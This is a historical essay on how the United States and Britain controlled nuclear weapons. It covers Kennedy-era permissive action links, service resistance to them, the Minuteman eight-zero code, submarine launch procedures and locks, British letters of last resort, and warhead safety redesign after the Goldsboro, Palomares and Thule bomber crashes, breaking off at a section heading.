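On October 20, Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs issue new orders to the American personnel at the Jupiter missile bases in Turkey. They were not to fire without Kennedy's personal authorization, even if the Soviet Union attacked their bases in reprisal for American action in Cuba. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts what happened when Kennedy asked Nitze about the Jupiters on October 22, a few hours before announcing a naval blockade of Cuba.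 Nitze said the Chiefs considered the existing instructions sufficient and objected to repeating them. He added that, in the Chiefs' view, a Soviet attack on NATO required them to execute the European Defense Plan immediately, "which is nuclear war."

Kennedy insisted on a new order, and within an hour Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent it to NATO's commander. It covered the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy. If an attack came, American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them."

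Kennedy was worried about the Americans at the sites, although the order would also have applied to a Turkish crew that tried to seize a missile. Launching a Jupiter required an American key as well as an allied one, and he told Nitze that the men at the sites might fire because they thought the United States was under attack. Stern had described a similar danger to Acheson, and Wiesner had listed unauthorized use by American forces under high tension as something a lock should prevent. The exchange is strong evidence that Kennedy cared about presidential control, although it took place four months after he approved the locks and cannot prove why he did so.

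The order also relied on the people whose judgment Kennedy doubted. If every Jupiter had had a lock and a distant headquarters had held the codes, the crews could not simply have armed their warheads, even if Taylor's message had never reached them.

Kennedy was willing to relax other controls during the crisis. On October 25, NSAM 199 canceled part of an earlier restriction on loading weapons on NATO's alert aircraft. Censors have removed some of the description from the Pentagon's custody history, but the passage probably refers to the two-stage bombs that Kennedy had kept off these aircraft in April.

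On March 22, 1963, NSAM 230 gave the program the "highest national priority" (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). The next month the Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey under the secret agreement that had helped to end the Cuban crisis (National Security Archive, 2023). These missiles had been due to receive locks first, so the new priority must have been mainly for the other NATO weapons. It may have reflected the lessons of the crisis or simply the difficulty of finishing such a large program by August 1964.

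NSAM 230 still applied only to weapons in NATO. By August 10, 1963, officials were also considering locks for other weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a paper of that date on a permissive link for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States.

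## Why did the armed services resist the locks, and how fully were they installed?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to locks in the spring of 1961, a year before Kennedy ordered them. They considered Marvin Stern's proposal to put an "interlock" in the weapons in Europe and concluded that the arrangements there were satisfactory and needed no change. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, analyzed Stern's memorandum and the Chiefs' reply that July and disagreed with most of the reply.

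### The military case

A lock gives a weapon one more way to fail in war. A missing code could disable every weapon that depended on the same headquarters, whereas a mechanical fault might disable only a single bomb. This would give the Soviet Union an extra reason to attack that headquarters first.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee in September 1962, shortly before he left to command NATO's forces, that locks had a useful purpose in certain areas. But he expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous," according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. He did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a message had failed to arrive. He said that a device somebody had hurried through could leave the United States "disarmed in effect."

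Representative Holifield had seen grounds for this worry at one base the committee visited in 1960, where the Americans relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that better links would be working by the end of 1962. If that schedule held, the links would be ready before most of the locks.

Haste was also a reasonable concern. Jerome Wiesner had admitted to Kennedy that the available equipment "leaves something to be desired," although he thought it good enough to start a crash program.

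The Chiefs also thought existing custody was adequate. American custodians knew how to destroy their weapons if an enemy was about to capture them, and had the means to do it. Some of the high-level studies of 1961 and 1962 agreed that physical security was enough and recommended no new hardware, according to Stevens. Commanders also had written orders, and a lock would add little if troops obeyed them. A National Security Archive summary reprinted by OpEd News quotes an instruction, in force by October 1961, that units were not to fire nuclear weapons, or make final preparations to fire them, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe.

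The Chiefs' last objection was that the locks might let someone bypass the chain of command, which carried orders to fire from the President down through successive commanders. Whoever controlled a weapon's codes could overrule a commander in the field by withholding them. Stern seems to have believed that his interlock would not affect the chain of command. But Pender liked the electronic version partly because it might let the President control the final arming himself, so the Chiefs had reason to be suspicious.

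### Pender's answer

The Chiefs argued that forces ready to fight could not also be absolutely secure. Someone had to weigh military needs against trust among the allies, faith in military discipline, American law and international politics. Pender accepted the need for a balance but saw no reason why the military should decide it. He wanted the services to state what readiness required, other departments to judge the drawbacks in their own fields, and the President to settle disagreements. He noted that the Chiefs had cited political reasons for giving certain Turkish forces nuclear weapons on alert, but had not referred the question to the State Department.

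Pender also objected to the Chiefs' standard of safety. They called the weapons "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed upon them." He replied that this made everything relative, and that an outsider could not tell how much safety the military had given up.

The Chiefs had assumed that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." Pender called this a false issue, because a lock might be worth having if it made weapons much safer and only slightly less ready. He also thought that a kind of lock that did not exist in 1961 might improve both. This electronic lock would have its own communications and visibly arm the warhead, so a launch officer cut off from headquarters could treat the arming as a final warning or even an order to fire.

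Pender was most disturbed by the impression that commanders would fire almost automatically once they believed they were under attack, without waiting for the President. He also noticed that the Chiefs had described how custodians would keep weapons from an enemy, but not how they would stop an ally from seizing and using them.

Pender was arguing for a larger State Department role, and he was reporting an impression, which is weaker evidence than a quotation. But it fits what Paul Nitze told Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, that the Chiefs thought a Soviet attack on NATO meant immediate nuclear war.

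The argument from discipline also depended on the most senior officers being reliable. General Thomas Power led the Strategic Air Command (SAC) from 1957 to 1964. A general who had reported to him later recalled worrying that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force.

### Congress has second thoughts

By September 1962 the Joint Committee, which had done much to start the program, shared some of the military's objections. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had wanted locks to guard against particular dangers, such as sabotage, espionage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country. It had not wanted them on weapons aboard American ships and entirely under American control, where they might cause delay without any benefit. The committee had written to warn Kennedy against putting locks in every weapon system before anyone had experience using them.

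Lemnitzer agreed. He saw little reason for locks where no foreigner could get at the weapons, and he wanted someone to examine the question very carefully before going further. By this time neither man opposed locks on weapons within reach of allied forces, but both disagreed with the White House about weapons that only American forces could reach.

### From "prescribed" to "permissive"

Stevens reports that during the studies of 1961 the services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link." Although the hardware was the same, he calls the change subtle but critical because it reflected the argument between civilians and the military over control. "Prescribed" suggests that someone outside the unit dictates what it may do, while "permissive" suggests a device that lets the unit act.

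The new name was in use by October 31, 1961, when Secretary of State Rusk wrote to Kennedy about "permissive links." In September 1962, Holifield still told Lemnitzer that he had planned a hearing on the "Prescribed Action Link," but he used "permissive link" for the rest of the discussion. Lecture slides by Bellovin (2004) give the original name as "Prohibited Action Link," but Holifield's usage at the time makes "prescribed" much more likely.

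### Flat batteries

Air Force units with custody of missiles received kits for installing the first locks about seven months after the AEC provided the money, which Stevens considers a remarkable emergency effort. These electromechanical locks later became Category A.

The United States also needed a way to store the codes and release them when the President gave permission. Don Cotter and Leon Smith, the Sandia engineers who had demonstrated the lock in Washington, joined military officers in Europe to devise a method.

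Then the batteries and battery chargers began to cause trouble. Troops entered codes through a portable controller that needed its own power, so a crew with a valid order and the right code could not unlock the weapon if the battery was dead. The military had feared this kind of failure, though it came from ordinary support equipment rather than the coded switch.

A later model shows how much upkeep such equipment could need. Butler and Robinson (1993), in *Characteristics and Development Report for the T1576 Power Supply*, describe a rechargeable power pack that Sandia developed for these controllers. It had 24 nickel-cadmium cells connected in series, so one bad cell could weaken the whole pack. The locks reintroduced the kind of battery upkeep that thermal batteries had freed troops from in the 1950s.

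Two more Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, took over from Cotter and Smith in Europe. They worked with the troops on equipment and procedural problems and reported back so that Sandia could change the design. Stevens writes that they also eased some of the "extreme resentment" among military personnel, who felt that civilians had forced the locks on them and that the hardware was unreliable.

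Stevens thinks it helped that Sandia trusted its technical staff to work almost alone in the field, even in disputes over money and authority that other organizations would have referred to senior managers. He gives no failure rate for the batteries and reports no case in which one kept a unit from carrying out a real order. Better batteries and chargers could fix the battery problems, so they support Lemnitzer's warning about haste more than a case against locks in general.

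### A reason to want the locks

Military resistance weakened mainly because commanders found that locks gave them more freedom to move their weapons. Weapons kept in a few storage sites are easy to guard but easy to destroy in a surprise attack. Sending them out to field units early in a crisis makes them harder to destroy, but puts them within reach of many more people, who are frightened and may have poor communications. A president who worried about unauthorized use therefore had a strong reason to delay sending out unlocked weapons. Locks allowed the weapons to leave storage while the codes stayed at a higher headquarters.

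This undercut the Chiefs' premise that no device could improve both safety and readiness. A locked weapon takes slightly longer to arm than an unlocked one in the same place, but an unlocked weapon is useless if it is still in its bunker when the bunker is hit. The benefit still depended on the codes reaching the troops in time, so dispersal did not resolve Lemnitzer's objection about communications.

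### Twenty years of installation

The program Kennedy approved in 1962 was due to finish in August 1964, but it ran late. On July 22, 1964, the Deputy Secretary of Defense sent McGeorge Bundy a modified installation plan. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) confirmed that the Pentagon and the AEC would take responsibility for the work. The attached schedule set requirements for each weapon system in 1964, 1965 and 1966. Censors have removed parts of the schedule, so it is hard to tell how much of the extension was delay and how much was new work.

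Ten years later many weapons still had no PAL. In 1974 an armed dispute broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which came close to war that summer over Cyprus. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the area did not have the locks, and that some of the two countries' military commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons.

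The Joint Committee had worried about this in 1960, and Kennedy's order should have dealt with it by 1964. The Chiefs had relied on trust among allies and on physical custody. In 1974 two allies were fighting each other, and a small American guard could not have held out for long against the host country's army.

The United States finished fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe about two years later. But in 1981, nearly 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of those weapons still had mechanical combination locks, the stopgap of 1962, instead of electrical ones. Some specialists do not count the mechanical locks as PALs, but officials in 1976 must have counted them if both statements are true.

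By that measure the program had met its minimum aim, since a soldier or an allied pilot could no longer arm a weapon in the normal way without a combination. It had done less about theft, because a mechanical lock could only delay a thief, while the newest electronic locks could make the stolen weapon useless.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

Outside NATO, the services could resist the locks more easily. The Navy's submarine missiles stayed out of the program. For the Air Force's Minuteman missiles, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision until officials had considered a feasibility report on a lock.

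Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense at the time, remembered a different outcome. In January 2004 he told Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who had become a critic of nuclear policy, that he had personally made sure the Minuteman force had locks. According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair replied that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination, because SAC had set it to eight zeros. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

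According to Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A*, Blair served in a launch center from 1972 to 1974. He recalled that, under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero. He thought SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with an authorized one.

The story spread, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM."

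Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. According to a Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, a panel in the launch center had eight small dials that "under normal conditions" would be set to 00000000. A crew member turned a switch on this panel to enable the missiles, which made them ready to accept a launch command. The checklist had no step for dialing in a code. By March 1978 there was a new panel, and the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code before turning the switch.

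The most important document, SAC's official history for 1977, describes a program called Rivet Save, which removed "the launch enable code" from the launch centers and ended their independent ability to launch. From then on, the crew would receive the unlock code as part of the order to fire. The launch centers must therefore have held the code until 1977.

Blair is therefore right on the main point. Before 1977 a Minuteman crew did not need a code from outside to enable its missiles. The Air Force's denial might still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the command to the missiles. The zeros may have been that code, or they may have been the dial setting at which the panel passed on a different code stored inside it.

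Other parts of Blair's account are less certain. His service and the manual he quotes both date from the early 1970s, so the evidence for the 1960s is thinner, although he writes that no checklist mentioned unlock codes from 1962 until the 1978 revision. His explanation of SAC's motive fits what the Joint Chiefs had written in 1961, but he cites no order to set the dials to zero for that reason. Nextgov also reports his charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, but that directive covered only weapons under NATO commands, and the Pentagon was still undecided about Minuteman a year later. The Minuteman control was also not strictly a PAL, because it determined whether the missile would accept a launch command, not whether the warhead could arm.

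The Air Force followed a similar timetable with its bombers. It had fitted them with coded switches by 1976 or 1977, mainly because officials had begun to take the danger from insiders seriously. This is hard to reconcile with Stern's claim in 1961 that some American bombers already had coded controls, unless he meant an early or limited system.

After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair had urged it to activate the Minuteman locks as a protection against terrorists. The passage he quotes from SAC's history gives another reason for activating them. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer launch crews, so each crew would be on duty more often. To make the extra shifts bearable, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. Blair writes that crews had long done this anyway, violating the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons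 or their controls. To permit it officially, SAC needed another safeguard against unauthorized launch, and it chose a code that the crew did not have.

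## Why did submarine missiles go without coded locks until the 1990s?

From 1977, a Minuteman crew could not launch its missiles without a code that came with the order to fire. The crew of an American missile submarine needed no such code for another 20 years. A submarine on patrol carried everything its crew needed to launch its missiles, and the Navy relied on the crew to fire them only when the President gave the order.

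### How a submarine could launch

The order would arrive by radio as a coded emergency action message, which only the President or a lawful successor could authorize. In an article for the Naval Submarine League in about 1988, John Weinstein, who worked in the Navy's nuclear warfare division, drew on two unclassified Navy memoranda to describe the next steps.

A team of two first checked that the message was genuine. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, each checked it as well. The team then worked out which missiles the message called for, and the captain and executive officer verified the result.

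Different people controlled the keys needed for a launch. Only a two-person team could get the keys to the fire-control system, which prepares the missiles and assigns their targets. Only the captain could get the key to the launcher system, and the weapons officer controlled the firing key. During a simulated launch that PBS NewsHour watched aboard the USS *Pennsylvania*, the weapons officer also held the trigger. The captain and the executive officer each had to authorize the launch to the crew in a set form of words, and the captain could stop it at any point. Most of the rest of the crew also had to take part.

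Officers checked the message to find out whether an order was real. In Senate testimony, Feaver (2017) explained that such checks show an order comes from the national command authority, meaning the President or a successor, rather than from "some rogue element." The checks protected a crew from being deceived but couldn't stop officers who knew they had no order, because the message contained nothing that the launch equipment needed.

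### The Navy's case

Kennedy's 1962 program covered weapons in Europe that allied troops could reach or that American units might fire too early in a battle. Missile submarines had neither problem, because no ally had custody of their weapons and no enemy army could overrun them. The Navy did have PALs on a few weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, but activated them only when the weapons were ashore.

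The Navy also held that a launch needed too many people for anyone to carry it out without authority. Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, who had directed nuclear warfare planning on the Navy staff, recalled this position in a letter from about 1999, printed in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*. He complained that the critics believed mechanical locks were better than "personal ones" and played down how carefully the Navy selected and trained its crews.

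Other officers worried about reliability. Jerry Miller, a retired admiral, warned in a 1987 letter in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions* that if PALs made the new Trident submarines considerably less reliable, the country would depend on them less for deterrence. He thought this would be bad for peace and for the Navy's future role. The Navy had some reason to distrust added devices because the safety mechanism in its W47 warhead had left many of those warheads unable to explode. But Miller had no estimate of how a PAL would affect Trident's reliability, and he suggested that some younger officers build a model to find out.

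### Would a code have reached the submarines?

Seawater blocks most radio signals, so it seemed risky to make a submarine's missiles depend on a code from shore. In January 1988, *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, printed two opposing views of submarine communications side by side.

The main article described the links to submarines as few, fragile and one-way. Very low frequency radio penetrates only about 30 feet of water, so a submarine had to trail a long antenna just below the surface to receive it. In a nuclear war, the messages would probably have to come from a small number of Navy relay aircraft, which would need fuel, runways and rested crews. Extremely low frequency radio reaches a submarine at its normal depth, but sending a three-letter signal took about 15 minutes. A single nuclear strike could also knock out the transmitting system.

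Holland answered that a submarine on alert was in constant communication with the national command system and began receiving launch messages before they reached the land-based missile centers. Weinstein wrote that an agency outside the Navy evaluated communications on every patrol and found virtually unbroken contact with submarines on alert over two decades.

The Navy had good reason to defend the reliability of its communications with submarines, because Trident competed with bombers and land-based missiles for money and for a place in the war plans. But better communications weakened the case against a lock, since any launch message that reached a submarine could also carry a code. A captain who received no message was not allowed to fire anyway. A 1984 Navy memorandum stated that "under no circumstances" could a captain arm and fire nuclear weapons without specific authorization from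 the national command authority.

A lock would therefore have prevented an authorized launch only if a valid order arrived with the code missing or garbled, or if the lock itself failed. A submarine could tolerate some of these problems better than a bomber. Holland pointed out that an enemy could not destroy submerged submarines in a first strike, so a president did not have to use them in a hurry. A bomber crew with a bad code might have only minutes before missiles hit its base, but a submarine could wait for someone to repeat the message.

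An attack on Washington was a harder case, because a lawful successor might survive and be able to reach the submarines but no longer have the codes. The government could reduce this risk by keeping copies of the codes at several command posts, though more people would then have access to them. Holland thought it virtually impossible that the United States would be left without a lawful commander, but his article did not address codes.

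Submarines without locks may also have had an advantage that was not acknowledged in American rules. An enemy that destroyed the whole government could not be certain that the surviving captains would obey the rule against firing without orders.

### The critics

According to Holland, nobody made an issue of unauthorized launches from submarines until the late 1970s, when supporters of land-based missiles raised it, followed by academics. The timing makes sense, because submarines became the obvious exception once Minuteman crews needed an outside code. Holland added that the most eloquent of the academics had practical Air Force experience, a description that fits Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer.

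Harvard's Kennedy School held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Miller saw draft minutes and concluded that there was an organized effort to put PALs on Trident and give civilians control of them. By his account, the critics feared that a captain might "blow up the world," either alone or with the crew's help. He replied that they did not understand "special trust and confidence," a phrase from American officers' commissions. Like the Joint Chiefs when they appealed to discipline in 1961, he was asking outsiders to take the officers' reliability on faith.

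The Navy's argument about numbers is convincing for a captain acting alone, but less so for a small group of senior officers. Most sailors who take part in a launch never check the message themselves. If the captain, the executive officer and the two people who authenticate messages all said an order was genuine, the rest of the crew would probably believe them and do what they had practiced. A plot might therefore need only about five people, including the weapons officer, rather than most of the crew.

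The damage such a group could do was also growing. The main article in *Proceedings* estimated that a single Trident submarine carried about 192 warheads and projected that the fleet would shrink from 41 missile submarines in 1980 to perhaps 20 in 1997. It used these figures to show how much firepower the country would lose if it could not communicate with one submarine, but they also show how much one group of officers could use without permission. A smaller fleet has fewer crews that might launch without permission, but each controls a larger share of the arsenal.

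Miller returned to the subject in July 1988 with a *Proceedings* article, "Who Needs PALs?" R. J. Bassett and R. I. Widder continued the discussion in September, and Peter Feaver and P. Stein in October. By November the discussion had turned to the critics' loyalties. Miller had cited a claim that an FBI report linked the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, to Soviet disinformation. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral and the center's deputy director, replied in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1988) that the report made no such link.

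Holland made a similar argument a decade later, when he wrote that those who still feared unauthorized launches really wanted nuclear disarmament. Some of them may have wanted that, but their motives do not affect whether a few officers could launch a submarine's missiles.

### The Kirkpatrick commission

The policy changed after the Cold War ended. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee on "fail-safe and risk reduction," which worked from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Much of its final report is still secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes the public parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

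Cheney asked the committee whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a genuine order reliably and on time. He also asked it to assess a coded control device for nuclear weapons at sea and a device that could destroy a missile or bomb after launch, which might limit the damage if the first safeguards failed. To keep the work independent, the committee took briefings from experts outside the government, used "red teams" to challenge its thinking, and took account of dissenting views.

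The committee recommended a control that would prevent the use of submarine missiles without a message from outside. In September 1994 the Pentagon completed its Nuclear Posture Review, a broad study of American nuclear forces. According to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release* (1994), the review recommended that all American nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines," have coded control devices by 1997. It also called for better coded locks on Minuteman III missiles and B-52 bombers. The Navy had its new system fully in place by October 1, 1997. NTI found little public information about what became of the proposal for destroying weapons after launch.

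Much of the committee's reasoning is secret, so outsiders can't tell which argument persuaded it, but the end of the Cold War must have helped. The committee judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, which made it easier to accept a small risk that a lock would delay a launch. Defense Secretary William Perry likewise linked the review's changes to the end of the Cold War and the smaller role of nuclear weapons. The critics' main point had not changed since the 1980s and did not depend on the Soviet Union, because a group of officers could misuse their missiles in peacetime too.

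### A lock on the submarine

Like the Minuteman code, the new device controls the launch system and not the warhead, so it is not strictly a PAL. People often call it one, however. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), for example, reported that the Navy had installed PALs on all its submarine missiles by 1997. NTI describes the devices as additions to the submarines themselves. Britain and the United States also draw their Trident missiles from a shared stock in Georgia, and British submarines have no coded lock, so the American device is unlikely to be a permanent part of the missile.

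A control on the launch system can cover all 24 missiles on a Trident submarine at once, and engineers can install it without opening the warheads. It would not protect a warhead removed from its missile, but that matters less at sea, where a thief would have to get the warhead off a submerged submarine.

The crew is the harder problem, because a missile submarine's skilled technicians spend weeks at a time with its equipment and can reach a lock in the launch system more easily than one buried inside a warhead. According to a reader's summary of a book about a Trident submarine, posted on SQLServerCentral, a website for database specialists, a security review in the mid-1990s added safeguards. The summary also says the submarine's captain thought that the crew could in theory overcome all the safeguards if they worked together. This is weak, secondhand evidence, and it is unclear from the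 summary whether the captain was including the new safeguards.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain also keeps Trident missiles on submarines, and since the 1990s they have been its only nuclear weapons. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords whether the missiles would have coded control devices or PALs, as American nuclear weapon systems did. Lord Henley, replying for the government, declined to comment in detail and said only that the British deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995).

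John Gower, a former submarine commander who had been in charge of nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, later gave a fuller answer. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) states that the British system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic." Gower also infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies.

Only the British prime minister, or a deputy whom the prime minister has named in a crisis, can order an ordinary launch. Two people handle the order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers authenticate and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic equipment. Neither is the captain, so a captain acting alone could not declare a false message genuine. As in the American system before 1997, these checks establish whether an order is real but do not physically prevent a launch.

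Britain has no outside code because its government wants a submarine to be able to fire its missiles even after the country has been destroyed. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine with instructions for that situation. Nobody else knows what it says. A captain who suspects such an attack must go through a long series of checks before opening the letter. An enemy must allow for the possibility that the letter orders retaliation, even if it doesn't. If the missiles needed a code from London, an enemy could remove that possibility by killing everyone who held the code.

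A code kept aboard with the letter might stop a junior officer, but a captain and crew willing to ignore the rules could open the safe. Britain therefore has to choose between a lock that its crews cannot open on their own and a deterrent that can still be used if its government is destroyed.

The choice is harder for Britain than for the United States. Gower describes Britain as a relatively small country that an overwhelming strike could devastate. American leaders have a long line of successors and command posts scattered across a continent and in the air. A rogue British crew would also have fewer weapons, because a 2010 defense review limited each British submarine to 40 warheads, about a fifth of the load that *Proceedings* reported for a Trident submarine in 1988.

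British submarines are also less ready to fire than they were during the Cold War. They patrol at several days' notice to fire, and their missiles have had no assigned targets since 1994. These measures make an accidental or hasty launch less likely. They protect less well against a disloyal crew, because the notice period depends on the crew following orders and the submarine carries target information.

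According to the World Socialist Web Site, the BBC concluded in 2007 that Britain was the only nuclear power without a fail-safe. The article compares Britain only with the United States, Russia and France, so it does not support a claim about every nuclear state. The contrast with the United States does hold, since American submarines have needed a code from outside since 1997 and NTI's 2026 summary mentions no later change. In 2019 Gower still attributed Britain's lack of such a code to the last-resort policy.

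## How did engineers redesign warheads to survive crashes and fires?

A coded lock offers little protection when a bomber breaks up in midair, because the danger then comes from wreckage, fire and stray electricity. American engineers learned how serious this danger was from three bomber crashes in the 1960s. At Goldsboro, North Carolina, a falling hydrogen bomb went through almost every step toward a full nuclear explosion. At Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, conventional explosive in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The laboratories eventually found different ways to deal with the electrical weakness exposed at Goldsboro and the weakness in the explosive exposed by the other two crashes.

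### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing, and two Mark 39 bombs fell out as the plane broke up. Each had a yield of about four megatons. Sandia's engineers examined the remains and reported the following month.

The first bomb behaved much as if its crew had dropped it on purpose. A pin kept its generator from working, and a lanyard let the crew pull the pin from the cockpit. The pin had to move sideways to come out, so a fall alone should not have removed it. But the bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, and this pulled the pin out. The generator then supplied power as the bomb left the aircraft. Pressure-sensing switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries activated. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) prints this sequence from a 1987 Sandia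 review.

The signal did not reach the detonators because one more switch, the ready/safe switch, was still open. To close, it needed a 28-volt signal that the crew would normally send from the cockpit, but they had left the control on "safe."

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Defense Department's summary says there was no explosion, but the 1987 review says the bomb's conventional explosive detonated. Part of the bomb's fusion stage is still in the ground.

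The popular version of the story comes from a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The 1961 findings support this for the first bomb. Neither bomb had both completed its arming sequence and turned its last switch to "armed," but the two are easy to confuse. The National Security Archive first named the second bomb as the closer call and corrected its account within days.

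The memo also doesn't show how likely an explosion was. The first bomb's switch worked as designed, and the worry is how easily a fault could have closed it. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film that mentions about 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a short circuit or a crew member bumping the control could cause this. These incidents make Jones's alarm reasonable, but nobody can use them to calculate the odds for Goldsboro without knowing how often a bomber breaking apart sends 28 volts down the wrong wire.

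One-point safety would not have helped, because the danger was that the bomb would fire all its detonators in the normal way. As an immediate step, the engineers advised speeding up an existing program to remove the lanyards from bombs on airborne alert.

### Palomares and Thule

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares. Seven of the eleven crew members died. One bomb landed largely intact, and the Navy recovered another from the sea in April. The conventional explosive in the other two detonated when they hit the ground. The bombs' one-point safety held, so there was no nuclear yield, but the explosions spread plutonium over farmland. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

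Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway at Thule. Burning fuel engulfed its four bombs, and their explosive went off. Again there was no nuclear yield, but the cleanup took four months. Workers removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

The Air Force stopped flying bombers on airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. This was probably the most effective safety measure of the period. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of outside experts, found that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. New warhead designs don't explain most of this improvement, because by 1990 only about half the stockpile had the electrical safety system that Sandia developed after these crashes.

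### What "one in a million" means

Before 1968, a typical military requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Sandia's designers had meant it to apply to a weapon already in an accident. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, saw that the figure would be politically indefensible if it applied to each weapon, because a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would then have about one chance in 100 of producing an accidental nuclear explosion.

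On March 14, 1968, Walske issued new standards for detonations caused by faulty components:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
- In an accident or other abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure.

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit is about one chance in 100,000 over their whole lifetimes. Designers cannot meet the second limit, or the one-point standard that followed in April, by showing that accidents are rare. Neither limit covers someone who deliberately sends the correct signals.

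The numbers are useful as design targets because reviewers can use them to reject a design with an obvious route to detonation, but accident records cannot confirm them. The United States counted 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with a nuclear yield. These accidents involved many different weapons, and some of the early bombs had no fissile core inside. Even if all 32 had tested the same weapon in the same way, the record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a nuclear detonation was below about 9 percent per accident. Confirming a chance of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation.

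Walske also told the AEC that he did not expect the new standards to add time or cost to weapon development. If so, designers must have believed that their existing methods were good enough.

### Burned circuit boards

Two Sandia managers had already begun to doubt this. In mid-1966 Bob Peurifoy, who had earlier added launch-sensing switches to the Thor and Jupiter warhead, began studying the state of weapon safety. He and Carl Carlson, who had written the laboratories' first joint safety statement, exchanged essays on it for about a year. Peurifoy proposed replacing switches that closed on a plain 28-volt current with ones that needed a special signal. Aircraft are full of wires carrying 28 volts, which made the older kind of switch the weakness at Goldsboro.

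In 1968 Sandia's vice president for weapon development, Jack Howard, put William Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. Stevens recalls asking for about six technical staff, a good supervisor and two years' funding, and offering in return that the group would improve safety by orders of magnitude or disband. He was never sure that Howard had formally agreed, but he told his staff to work as if Howard had. Stan Spray became the supervisor, and his division worked out the new design.

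Stevens's first rule was that the design must not depend on arguments about probability. He had seen contractors use elaborate diagrams of possible faults to claim that the chance of an accidental detonation was one in ten billion or smaller, with no data to support the figure. His staff tested the method on an imaginary electric stove, whose switches resembled those in a weapon, so they could discuss it without secrecy problems. Even Sandia's fastest computer could not handle all the ways the stove might fail.

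The group then heated, crushed and shorted real components. Earlier analysts had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Plummer and Greenwood call some of these assumptions grossly misleading. The plastic around circuit boards insulates well when cool, but heat can turn it to char, which conducts electricity. A fire could therefore connect circuits that designers had kept apart.

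The group filled a room with burned circuit boards to show to managers and visiting officials. Sandia had just finished developing the W72, a warhead for the Navy's Walleye glide bomb, when tests showed that it had the same problem. At Sandia's urging, the AEC halted production and recalled the few units already delivered, and engineers fitted them with fuses.

### How the new design works

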